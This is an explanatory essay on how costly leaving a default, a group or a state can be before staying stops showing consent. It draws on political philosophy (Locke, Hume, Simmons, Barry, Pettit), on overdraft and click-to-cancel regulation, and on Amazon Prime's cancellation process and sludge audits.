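People can leave a default without having thought about it, just as they can stay with one. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar divide the cost of opting out into *mechanical costs*, the effort of selecting something else, and *information costs*, the effort of finding out whether something else is better. Economists often combine the two and treat both as reasons for staying. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that high information costs may stop people from learning about the alternatives without stopping them from leaving. They call a default "slippery" if people readily leave it uninformed.

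They illustrate this with a numerical example that fits a choice between a basic and a generous health plan. Everyone values the basic plan at 0. The generous plan is worth −10 to 60% of people, because they would pay for cover they never use, and 20 to the other 40%. People know these proportions, but finding out which group they belong to has a cost. Switching plans has a mechanical cost of 1.

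On average, the generous plan is worth

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2.

Someone who starts on the basic plan and doesn't learn which group she is in will therefore switch, because she expects to gain 2 and switching costs 1. If she learned her group first, she would switch only if she was in the 40%, so her expected net gain would be 0.4 × (20 − 1) = 7.6. The information is worth 7.6 − 1 = 6.6 to her. If getting it costs more than that, she switches without it. The same calculation for someone who starts on the generous plan gives a value of 5.4.

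| Cost of finding out | If the basic plan is the default | If the generous plan is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.4 | 40% leave, all informed | 60% leave, all informed |
| Between 5.4 and 6.6 | 40% leave, all informed | Nobody leaves or finds out |
| Above 6.6 | Everyone leaves, nobody informed | Nobody leaves or finds out |

The mechanical cost is 1 throughout the table, yet the share of people who leave ranges from none to all. In the bottom row, everyone ends up on the generous plan whichever default they started with, and it is the wrong plan for 60% of them. Residents who start on the basic plan are free to leave it, and all of them do, but most make themselves worse off. An inspector who saw everyone leave would be right that they were free to, but might also wrongly conclude that they knew what they wanted.

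This changes what we should expect from procrastination, which Blumenstock and colleagues thought helped keep employees at their defaults. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that a procrastinator may put off learning about her options rather than leaving the default. If the alternative looks better at a glance, she will switch at once and never work out whether it is. Whether she stays or leaves depends on what she believes before she has learned anything.

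The example assumes that people know the averages and act on them, which is optimistic. If they wrongly thought that 80% of people lose from the generous plan, its expected value would seem to be −4. They would then stay in the basic plan if it were the default and leave the generous plan if that were the default. So anyone who can influence what uninformed people believe can make the same default sticky or slippery, and some firms have a strong financial reason to try.

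### The overdraft default

In 2010, American regulators changed a default for bank accounts. Banks had been letting customers overdraw with a debit card or at a cash machine and charging them for it. Under the new rule, a bank could charge for these overdrafts only if the customer had signed up for overdraft coverage. Otherwise, it would normally decline the transaction at no charge. Regulators cited the success of automatic pension enrolment and expected most people to stay with the new default.

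According to Willis, the typical overdraft from a card purchase had been about $20 and the typical fee $27. If the overdraft is repaid in a week, that fee equals an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. Customers who overdrew at least five times a year were 14% of the total and paid over 90% of the fees. Banks most wanted to sign up these customers, the same ones regulators most wanted to protect.

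Banks made leaving the default as easy as they could. They sent out stamped, addressed cards with a box to tick, and let customers sign up by pressing a button on a cash machine. Some stationed employees beside the machines or telephoned customers who often overdrew. Staying could take more effort than leaving, because banks kept marketing to customers who said no. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe this kind of design as having a negative opt-out cost.

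By the end of 2010, about 15% of all accounts at a group of large banks had left the default. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, 45% had. Most people kept the default, but those it was meant for were the most likely to leave it. By 2012, some of the large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers for overdraft coverage.

Some frequent overdrafters may have learned from experience that the coverage was worth its price, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar allow. But the surveys Willis cites suggest widespread confusion. Nearly two-thirds of those who said they had signed up gave avoiding bounced paper cheques as one reason, although the rule didn't apply to cheques. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey, over half of people who had recently paid one of these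 overdraft charges didn't believe they had agreed to the coverage. More than three-quarters of those who had overdrawn said they would rather have a purchase declined than pay $35.

Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when the decision is confusing, people are unsure what they want, and a motivated firm opposes the default and can reach them. Pension enrolment worked better partly because employers and pension providers generally wanted workers to join. A superintelligence's defaults could meet the same opposition if private companies were allowed to compete with them. An insurer might persuade residents to abandon a good health plan, and its task would be easier because each resident could leave with one sentence. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that extra friction can do good when false beliefs would otherwise lead people into bad choices, but they doubt that disclosures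 and additional signatures do much against a determined seller.

Some banks put the overdraft question on the form for opening an account, with one box for accepting the coverage and another for refusing it. Either answer took a single tick, so leaving the default took no more effort than staying. But neither answer showed that the customer understood the offer or knew about the fees. Similarly, neither a resident's one-sentence request to leave her health plan nor her silence would show that she understood what she was giving up or keeping.

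## How costly leaving can be before consent is empty

Hardly any government has asked its citizens for their consent. Some philosophers, going back to Plato, have argued that most citizens consent anyway by staying in a country they could leave. In this argument, the political order is the default and emigration is the way to opt out. Critics reply that leaving can mean giving up so much that staying is no evidence of consent. The *exit cost* is everything a person gives up by leaving a relationship, a group or a ruler, including the value of what they leave behind.

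A hypothetical citizen, Marta, lives comfortably in the country where she was born. The state assigns her a house, a job and a doctor, and she likes all three. Any adult may leave by signing a form, and the state pays the fare. But if Marta left, she would lose the house and the job, her qualifications would not be recognized abroad, and her mother and nearly all her friends would stay behind. She would have enough to live on, but she would probably be lonely for years. She has never signed the form. Has she consented to the state's rule?

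### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

John Locke held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Few people ever consent openly, so Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) counts many things as tacit consent, including owning land, taking a lodging for a week, travelling on the highway and, in effect, merely being in the country.

For Locke, tacit consent creates a duty to obey only while a person enjoys some part of a country's territory. A landowner who has given only tacit consent may therefore sell his land and join another country, or found a new one wherever land is vacant, whereas someone who has expressly promised allegiance is normally bound for good. But the landowner has to give up his land to leave, and a son can't ordinarily inherit his father's estate without joining the state it belongs to. Locke does not think these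 losses make the consent any less real. By his account, Marta consents to obey every time she walks down her street, although living quietly under a country's laws does not make her a full member of it.

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance to the country of their birth, and Hume thought it absurd to infer a choice from the behaviour of someone who denies having one. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country, even if he wants to. Hume argued that saying he consents by staying is like saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though he "was carried on board while asleep" and would have to leap into the ocean and die to leave it.

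The man on the ship never chose to board, and leaving would kill him. If he had bought a ticket, leaving mid-voyage would still kill him, but he would have accepted the captain's authority before boarding, when he could have walked away. Hume says the "truest" tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince and laws. A choice made when leaving was easy can therefore still count after leaving becomes hard. Marta never had the chance to make that choice, because she was born on board.

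Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought that it had hardly ever existed and that authority must usually rest on something else. He didn't conclude from this that people may disobey. A good ruler may deserve obedience from people who never agreed to its rule, but it can't claim that they agreed by staying.

The ship and the peasant are easy cases because the man on the ship would drown if he left and the peasant can't afford the fare. Marta's case is harder because her fare is paid for and she would survive leaving.

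### When silence counts as consent

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts from a case in which silence plainly does count. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that everyone must attend. "Any objections?" he asks, and nobody speaks. The members have consented, and they are now obliged to come on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for taking silence this way:

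- the situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows it;
- she has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do so;
- she can tell when that period ends;
- objecting is reasonably easy;
- objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

Objecting would not be reasonably easy if board members had to do a perfect back handspring to object. It would be too harmful if the chairman was also the local magistrate and always dismissed and imprisoned objectors. But silence still counts as consent if members are merely nervous about speaking to him or afraid that he won't give them a lift to the station. Simmons admits that he can't draw the line between such cases very clearly.

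Even if leaving is easy, a right to leave at any time may fail one of these conditions. If the period for objecting never ends, silence never comes to count as consent. The board members' silence counted because the meeting ended, whereas a resident who hasn't left yet may still be deciding.

A state might be able to meet the conditions by formally presenting people with the choice. Simmons quotes a passage from Plato's *Crito* in which Athens lets every man, once he has come of age and seen how the city is run, take his property and go wherever he likes. Athens treats those who stay as having agreed to obey. The political theorist Joseph Tussman thought such a choice would be voluntary even though emigration is unpleasant. He argued that calling it involuntary confuses convenience with necessity.

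Simmons accepts that a state could help poor people to emigrate, which would address the case of Hume's peasant. But no state can move a person's home, family and friends along with them, and these are what most people value most. Emigration may well be a "disaster", if only a small one, in which case even a carefully designed procedure would routinely fail the condition about harmful consequences.

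By these conditions, Marta has probably not consented. Simmons says in passing that the board members' silence would mean nothing if they could object only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits, and Marta's position is much like that. Her contentment doesn't change this, because Simmons distinguishes approving of something from performing an act that gives someone a right. Marta can like her neighbour's taste in furniture without authorising him to redecorate her kitchen. Simmons allows that people who enjoy a state's benefits may owe it something out of fairness or gratitude, but not because they consented.

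The board members could object and keep their seats, whereas Marta can object only by leaving. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) tries to revive tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. Under such a definition, dissent has to be easy, but emigration doesn't. Marta's silence would mean more if she could refuse the doctor or protest about the house and still live near her mother.

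### Staying for lack of an alternative

In a different work, Locke also described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see, and who would rather stay than go. Locke concluded that the man stays willingly, even though he can't leave. If that is right, we need to know why people stay as well as how hard it would be for them to leave.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti defined voluntary choice along these lines, building on G. A. Cohen's work on whether poor workers are forced to take the jobs they do. A choice is not voluntary if a person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. In Olsaretti's example, Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way, so her staying is not voluntary. Another woman, Wendy, lives in a city surrounded by an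 electrified fence. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the city has everything she could want and she has no wish to go.

Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, so a person can't make her choice involuntary just by disliking the other options. Marta would have enough to live on abroad, and if that makes emigration acceptable, she stays voluntarily. Even if no life so far from her mother could be acceptable, she would still be staying voluntarily if she stayed because she liked her life. She would be staying involuntarily if she came to hate the country and stayed only because the alternative was so bleak. An observer would see no difference between these two cases, because in both she would live in the same house and the form would be unsigned.

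Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, uses similar reasoning to argue that people consent to a state by living in it. He thinks that most residents of liberal democracies stay because they want to, and guesses that fewer than one American in ten would rather leave but can't. For the rest, he says, staying is "positively attractive in absolute terms", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. By contrast, someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood likes the tree only in comparison with the water. Puryear also points out that Simmons now accepts part of this. In a 2010 essay, Simmons wrote that a person whose exits have been secretly blocked may still freely choose to spend the evening at home, but that consent given *only* for lack of options typically doesn't bind.

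Puryear also argues that people can consent without meaning to. A host tells his guests that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. One guest hears this, gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks she has to pay, and most people would probably agree. He thinks someone can even consent without realising it, if she could reasonably be expected to know what staying means. But the example seems convincing partly because the guest could easily have left before ten and missed only the rest of the party. If the host lived on an island and the last boat had left at six, his announcement would not bind anyone.

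Puryear's idea of wanting to stay is also very broad. His list of reasons includes loyalty, attachment to places and people, and "even just inertia". But inertia can keep people in arrangements they don't want, as it seems to have done with some of the Afghan employees whose savings rate was zero by default.

Staying willingly also doesn't amount to accepting someone's authority. Suppose whoever locked the door in Locke's story pushes a note under it to announce that anyone still in the room at noon agrees to pay rent. The man is glad to stay with his friend, but that is no evidence that he accepted the rent, which he had no way to refuse. Puryear himself says he is claiming only that people willingly remain in a state, which is different from willingly accepting its authority. He connects the two by arguing that they ought to know that staying counts as consent. But the man in the room knows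 this too, because he has read the note, and he still has no way to refuse the rent.

### The right to leave a group

A liberal state that tolerates illiberal religious and cultural communities must decide how to protect their members. Many political theorists rely on a right of exit but disagree about what it must include.

Chandran Kukathas requires the least of a right to leave. As Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. Each community may live by its own rules, however illiberal, but none may force anyone to stay. For Kukathas, the right to leave is the individual's only fundamental right, and it holds whether or not the community recognises it. He accepts that leaving may be extremely costly, but writes, "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (quoted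 in the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*).

Any upper limit on exit costs is worrying because people lose most by leaving the groups they care about most. A rule that groups must be easy to leave would condemn a close family or a loving congregation before a tennis club whose members cared little about it. It would also give officials an excuse to reform any community they disliked. But taken literally, Kukathas's view has the strange implication that the man on Hume's ship is free to leave if nobody on deck would hold him back, since the ocean is only a very high exit cost.

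Norton, in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), agrees with Kukathas that the state should tolerate illiberal associations, but insists that leaving them should be a real option. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, argue that a right to leave without coercion is not enough unless people also have the capabilities to use it. Susan Moller Okin, in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), called for "realistic" rights of exit. She argued that girls in many communities get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn from childhood to put other people first, so a right their brothers could use may be worth little to them. Being less able to leave also gives them less influence within the group, which has less reason to listen to members who can't credibly threaten to go.

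Fagan distinguishes three ways a culture can hold people back. It can forbid what they want to do, punish them for doing it, for instance by banishment, or shape them so deeply that leaving would mean becoming someone else. He thinks theorists of exit have overlooked the third. His main evidence is Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands, who have the same legal right to divorce as any other wife. They are raised to obey their husbands unconditionally and to see marriage as the mark of a mature woman. If they leave, their parents may refuse to take them back because of the disgrace. A wife whose husband beats her can therefore get a divorce, but it will most likely cut her off from her whole community. Fagan accepts that many people do leave the communities they grew up in, but denies that an equal right to leave gives everyone a similar chance of leaving.

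Does someone like this have an opportunity that she declines, or no opportunity at all? The political theorist Brian Barry discusses the general question in a chapter reprinted in Matravers and Pike (2003), *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*. Barry holds that opportunities are facts about the world. When the wind and tide are right, sailors have an opportunity to leave the harbour, and if they stay because of a religious omen, they have declined it. He is criticising Bhikhu Parekh, who holds that an option is not an opportunity for people whose culture does not dispose them to take it.

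Parekh's view implies that a contented believer has no opportunity to leave her church because she believes in it, which seems wrong. But Barry's sailors know that the tide has turned and could sail if they stopped believing in omens, whereas a woman who has learned since childhood that no decent life exists outside her community may be mistaken about what she would find if she left. She is more like the American employees who stayed in a default retirement plan because they didn't know they could choose.

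### Whose fault the cost is

Barry's own standard depends on where an exit cost comes from. He would let a church impose almost any rules on its members, provided that expulsion is the worst punishment for disobedience and that people who leave or are expelled do not suffer "gratuitous losses". He complains that those who praise the right of exit seldom insist that people must be able to use it in practice. He compares their position to the Peace of Augsburg. Under that sixteenth-century German settlement, subjects who rejected their prince's religion could emigrate, but they first had to pay off their debts to him, which could be impossible.

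In *Culture and Equality*, the book from which the chapter comes, Barry sorts exit costs into three kinds:

- *intrinsic* costs are the loss of what the group itself provides, as when an excommunicated Catholic can no longer receive the sacraments;
- *associative* costs arise when other people use their own freedom to avoid the person who left, as when old friends stop visiting;
- *external* costs are losses that the group has no right to impose, as when an employer sacks someone for leaving the employer's church.

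A liberal state should prevent external costs of leaving a group, such as fines, but it can't force a church to give communion to unbelievers or make members stay friends with someone who leaves. The size of the loss doesn't determine whether the person who leaves has a complaint against the group. A man may have none even if he loses every friend he has by leaving his sect, but he does have one if the sect fines him £10 for going. This answers the worry about the loving congregation, because a group is not at fault for being precious to its members, though it is little comfort to the man who lost his friends.

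Marta's case is harder to sort. She would miss her mother's company, but nobody would be imposing that loss. Losing her house looks like the ordinary end of a benefit if it goes to another family that needs it, but it would be a penalty if the state took it to discourage people from leaving. Barry's categories work best when a group lives inside a larger society whose courts can decide what it may impose. If the group is the state, it decides which losses count as penalties. It can also turn a penalty into an intrinsic cost by making itself the only provider. For example, if it has closed all the private clinics, people who reject its health plan are left without a doctor, even though they lose only what the state provides.

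### Dependency and domination

Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes Otsuka's thought experiment about a world where leaving a society is very easy. He imagines an enormous archipelago with more habitable islands than anyone needs and fast, cheap travel between them. Any group may claim an island and found a society, as long as it leaves enough for others. Otsuka argues that if people there chose to live under oppressive or hierarchical laws, respect for their choices would require us to accept those societies as legitimate. No real country is so easy to leave, so he is not defending any existing regime.

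Philosophers in the republican tradition explain why the ease of leaving might matter so much. They think a person is unfree if she lives under someone else's arbitrary power. Frank Lovett holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone has such power over them, and he measures their dependency by what leaving would cost them. A tyrant on Otsuka's archipelago would have little power over his subjects, because they could move to another island the same day.

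A simple version of the idea shows why comfort can increase dependency. Let *V* be the value of Marta's present life, *W* the value of the best life she could have elsewhere, and *m* the cost of moving. She will stay as long as *V* is at least *W* − *m*, so her ruler could make her life worse by

*V* − *W* + *m*

before she would do better by leaving. If *V* is 100, *W* is 40 and *m* is 10, the ruler has 70 units to play with. If it then improves her life to 130 and nothing changes abroad, it has 100. It has made her better off and more dependent at the same time. A benevolent ruler who wanted to reduce her dependency without harming her would have to cut the cost of moving or improve the alternatives, perhaps by helping independent doctors and landlords to compete with it.

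Dependency alone is not domination. A patient on a kidney machine depends completely on the nurse who runs it, but the hospital's rules and the law stop the nurse from doing as he pleases. This kind of control is central to Philip Pettit's definition of domination, quoted in *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017), by which one party dominates another in some choice if it has a power to interfere that the other doesn't control. If the state could move Marta to another town whenever it wished, and she had no say, it would dominate her even if it never used that power.

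Conversely, interference that a person controls does not make her unfree. Schmidt gives the example of someone who wants to eat less sugar and hands his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, on the understanding that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner locks him out of the cupboard but doesn't dominate him. A person can also control a power without constantly intervening. A rider whose horse is already going the right way can leave the reins slack and still be in control, because she would pull on them if the horse turned.

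Control in this sense differs from consent, since people can consent to a power and then lose all say over it. Even if Marta had knowingly accepted the state's rule at eighteen, when she had little to lose by leaving, Pettit would still ask whether she has any control over it now.

Schmidt applies this account to nudges. He thinks the usual defence of nudges, that people may choose otherwise, doesn't answer the worry about domination, because someone can keep all her options and still be subject to another's will. He argues that a government avoids dominating the people it nudges if it meets two conditions.

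The first is transparency. A watchful person must be able to detect each nudge with reasonable effort, and to find out how it works and why the government uses it, before it starts and while it lasts. Announcing a general policy is not enough, because even if a government admitted to using subliminal messages against drunkenness, people couldn't tell when they were seeing one. Defaults are generally more transparent, and Schmidt thinks they are often easier to understand than the rules for approving medicines or the European Union's farm policy. People can't control a nudge they don't know about, though De Marco and Douglas may be right that they can resist it.

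The other condition is democratic control. Citizens must have an equal share of influence over the government, and that influence must push policy in a direction they favour. Elections alone don't achieve this. Schmidt, following Pettit, also requires courts and regulators that check the government, and specialist organisations that challenge officials on subjects such as health or consumer rights. Individuals don't have to do this themselves if others do it for them. Schmidt adds that private companies nudge people without meeting either condition, so a public default, such as a strict privacy setting required of internet firms, can reduce domination overall.

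Schmidt makes a good case that democratic governments could meet these conditions for most nudges, but it is less clear that this would give Marta much control. The owner of the sweet cupboard can get his key back by himself, whereas Marta shares control of the state with millions of others and could be outvoted on housing every time. Schmidt replies that she could still contest the policy, and mentions nudges that let each person choose which default applies to them. Choosing her own default would be much more like having the key. The organisations that contest policies must also be able to understand the government's reasons, which would be far harder if the ruler were a superintelligence.

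### What each standard requires

None of these philosophers gives a figure for how costly leaving may be. They disagree partly because they are asking about different things. Marta may be staying voluntarily without having consented, and the state may dominate her even if she stays voluntarily and has consented. Her contentment is good evidence that she stays willingly, but poor evidence that she has consented, and no evidence of whether the state could interfere with her at will.

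The bare right to leave is the least convincing of the standards, since even the man on Hume's ship has it. The other standards are easier to meet if people can refuse one thing at a time. Marta loses so much by leaving because she has to reject everything at once. If she could turn down the doctor and keep the house, or turn down the house and stay in the town, she would still have her mother's company, and her silence about each would be better evidence of consent. No ruler could make leaving the country easy, because most of what she would lose is not the ruler's to give back, so her protection would have to come mainly from control over what the ruler may do to those who stay.

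| Standard | What it requires | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Locke: consent by residence | People may give up what they enjoy and go | Consents to obey, without becoming a full member |
| Hume: free choice | People think the matter is theirs to choose, and are able to go | Has not consented if she thinks she owes allegiance by birth |
| Simmons: meaningful silence | A clear choice with a time limit, and an objection that is reasonably easy and not extremely harmful | Has probably not consented |
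| Olsaretti: voluntary choice | People don't stay because they lack an acceptable alternative | Stays voluntarily as long as she stays because she likes her life |
| Puryear: willing residence | People want to stay, and should know that staying counts as consent | Consents |
| Kukathas: bare right of exit | Nobody forces people to stay | Free to leave |
| Okin: realistic right of exit | People have the schooling, means and upbringing to use the right | Has the fare, but may not be able to imagine another life |
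| Barry: no improper costs | The group adds no losses that it has no right to impose | Depends on why she would lose the house |
| Lovett: low dependency | Leaving is cheap, or nobody has arbitrary power over those who stay | Highly dependent, and dominated if the state's power is arbitrary |
| Pettit and Schmidt: control | People can detect how the ruler influences them, and share control over it | Depends on whether she and her fellow citizens could stop the state |

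## Legal limits on making exit hard

Lawmakers need a rule that an inspector can check, and the philosophers' standards don't specify details such as how many screens a cancellation page may have. The most common legal rule is that leaving must be about as easy as joining, so a customer who joined with one click must be able to leave with about as little effort. This symmetry standard spares regulators from deciding how much effort is too much, because the company's own sign-up process shows how simple it can make a form.

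### Three versions of symmetry

Under Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a music festival that asks for consent to marketing when people buy tickets online. Buyers can withdraw consent free of charge by phoning a call centre on working days between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The Board considers this a breach because phoning during office hours is more trouble than clicking a box online, which people can do at any time. But it doesn't require people to withdraw consent by exactly the same action they used to give it.

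The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its "click to cancel" rule in October 2024. It covered subscriptions and other sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. Sellers would have had to offer a way to cancel that was "at least as easy to use as the mechanism the consumer used to consent". A customer who had signed up online would have been able to cancel online, without talking to an employee or a chatbot unless she had dealt with one when joining. AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026) explains that sellers would also have needed her express informed consent before charging her.

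New York City's click-to-cancel rule has been in force since October 1, 2026. The city describes the requirement as "a straightforward cancellation process using the same method as sign up", according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). The rule covers gyms, streaming services and free trials that turn into paid plans. A company pays $525 for a first offence and $3,500 for a third or later one, and may have to compensate customers. The city expects residents to save between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year, a wide range that suggests the number of unwanted subscriptions is uncertain.

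### The federal rule and the EU's plans

The FTC's rule never took full effect. In July 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down on procedural grounds in *Custom Communications v. FTC*. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the FTC had not completed a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with a large enough effect on the economy. The decision therefore leaves open whether a symmetry rule would survive if the agency followed the right steps.

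Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reports that the FTC formally restored the earlier version of its rule in February 2026. That version dates from 1973 and covers little more than product-of-the-month clubs. The agency began a new rulemaking on March 11, but it offered no draft text and asked whether a new rule was even necessary, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026). By early October, it had not announced a replacement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress in 2025 that the agency protects consumers most when it wins cases in court, as quoted by the law firm Steptoe (2026). The FTC can still sue under a 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The Act does not define "simple" or require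 cancelling to be as easy as signing up.

In the EU, online traders have had to provide a withdrawal button since June 2026. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 7* (2025) points out that the button covers only the existing right to withdraw within 14 days of a purchase, though Retail Insight Network, a trade news site, called it "one-click cancellation". It doesn't help a customer who wants to cancel a streaming subscription in its third month. Germany and France already require a cancel button for such cases, and ECC-Net, a network of European consumer advice centres, wants people throughout the EU to be able to end a contract in two or three clicks.

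The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. It would require a termination button for every online subscription and reminders before renewals (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. The law would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

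One practice on the proposal's blacklist is judged by a test other than symmetry. MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business* (2026) paraphrases the rule as barring companies from making the steps for refusing or withdrawing "disproportionately more numerous, complex or time-consuming than is reasonably necessary". An inspector would compare the steps for leaving with what leaving reasonably requires, rather than with the steps for signing up. That takes more judgement than counting clicks, and companies will argue about what is necessary. But the test would still work where nobody had signed up for anything and there was no sign-up process to compare.

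### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Consumers often have trouble cancelling. In the EU's review of its consumer law, 69% of the consumers consulted had had some technical difficulty cancelling an online contract, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Sunstein cites a finding by the British charity Citizens Advice that companies at first refused nine in ten customers who tried to cancel. That figure comes from the charity's own cases, so it probably overstates how often companies refuse.

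The best-documented example of a company making it hard to leave was Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", and the FTC noted in its June 2023 complaint that Homer's epic is about a long and arduous war. By the agency's count, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join.

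To cancel, an Amazon Prime member first had to find the page for managing her subscription. The button there marked "End Membership" took her only to a page about the benefits she would lose. If she continued, Amazon offered her other ways to pay or a cheaper plan. She could cancel only on the page after that. Along the way she could also choose to keep her membership or have Amazon remind her later, and some links led out of the process altogether. The FTC alleged that Amazon's managers had slowed or rejected simpler designs because those designs would have reduced its profits.

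Amazon could have offered Americans a shorter way to cancel Prime. In 2022, it agreed with the European Commission to let members in Europe cancel in two clicks, but it kept the longer process in the United States. It simplified that process in 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

The case settled in September 2025, days after the trial began. Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, without admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, or time-consuming", and members must be able to cancel by the method they used to join. The FTC thus imposed much the same duty on Amazon alone two months after the symmetry rule was struck down. But no jury decided whether six clicks were too many to be "simple", so other companies learned little about where the legal limit is.

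### An experiment with consent banners

Six clicks take a minute or two, far less than forty forms and a year's wait. The FTC's case doesn't show how many people such a small obstacle stops, because members who gave up may have differed in other ways from those who finished. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* by running an experiment on the banners that websites use to ask visitors to accept tracking.

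In one experiment, forty people installed a browser extension that showed them consent banners as they used the web. The same people sometimes saw a button for refusing everything on the first page of the banner and sometimes had to go to another page to find it. Moving the button off the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the banner blocked the web page or sat at its edge made no difference.

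Friction had inflated the acceptance figures, as it had in the country with forty forms. The experiment was small, and people care much less about any one banner than about where they live. One more click wouldn't stop a resident who wanted to move near her ill father. The result is a better guide to the many minor defaults that people would change only if it took no thought than to decisions like hers.

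When the researchers put more detailed choices on the first page, consent fell by 8 to 20 percentage points. A banner with two equally prominent buttons can therefore meet the symmetry standard and still lead to different choices than a banner that lets people consent to each purpose separately.

Regulators have required that refusing consent, like withdrawing it, be as easy as giving it. In January 2022, the French data-protection authority announced that it had fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 British websites that used common consent tools and found that only 11.8% met the minimal requirements the researchers drew from European law.

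### How a sludge audit works

Comparing entry with exit can show that a process is unfair but may not show which step makes it unfair. In a sludge audit, the auditor maps every step a person has to complete, measures how long each one takes and how many people give up there, and asks what it is for.

Sunstein proposed in 2018 that governments and companies routinely audit themselves for sludge. The Paperwork Reduction Act already provides a basis for this in American law, because it requires a White House office to "minimize" the burden of federal forms and maximize their usefulness. Sunstein reads the two duties together as a rough cost-benefit test. But he found no systematic effort to see which forms pass it, and courts apparently can't strike down a form for being pointlessly burdensome. At $20 an hour, the time Americans spent on federal paperwork in 2015 was worth $195.6 billion.

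Some governments have since tried the method. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws good-practice principles from ten case studies conducted through the International Sludge Academy, a programme for public bodies that want to run audits. The cases involve government services, so they mostly concern people trying to get something rather than leave it. The same steps work for auditing an exit. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 residents who set out to leave their assigned health plan.

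| Step | Minutes | People who start it | People who finish it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right page | 6 | 1,000 | 900 | Nothing; the system could send a link |
| Confirm identity | 2 | 900 | 880 | Stops anyone else from cancelling her plan |
| Explain why she is leaving | 5 | 880 | 704 | Helps the system improve the plan |
| Read a comparison of plans | 10 | 704 | 634 | May prevent a mistake |
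| Print, sign and post a form | 25 | 634 | 317 | Repeats the identity check |

Fewer than a third of the people who try to opt out succeed, and it takes them 48 minutes. Half of those who reach the posted form give up there, and the form achieves nothing that the two-minute check didn't. The question about reasons is useful to the system, but it could be optional. If the auditor removed both steps and people dropped out at the remaining steps at the same rates, about 790 would opt out instead of 317, and each would spend 18 minutes doing so.

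The last column requires the most judgement. Some of the 70 people who stop while comparing plans may have discovered that they were better off staying, in which case the step helped them. Others may have found the comparison too hard. The counts don't distinguish between these groups, so the auditor has to ask people why they stopped. This kind of audit also starts with people who are already trying to leave, so it misses everyone who never noticed that they could.

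Amazon measured its cancellation process closely. A company can use the same figures an auditor would, showing where people give up on cancelling, to find the steps that keep the most customers. An audit therefore protects people only if the auditor wants them to be able to leave, or if someone else can see the results.

### Where the comparison with entry fails

In symbols, if joining takes effort *e* and leaving takes effort *c*, the symmetry standard requires

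*c* ≤ *e*.

Requiring exit to be as easy as entry works well against companies that sell subscriptions, because they want joining to be easy. A seller that added five screens to its cancellation process would have to add about as many to its sign-up process, and would lose new customers. A ruler who doesn't have to recruit anyone isn't under that pressure. If a resident needed forty forms to get into a housing scheme, the requirement would still let the ruler demand forty more before she could leave.

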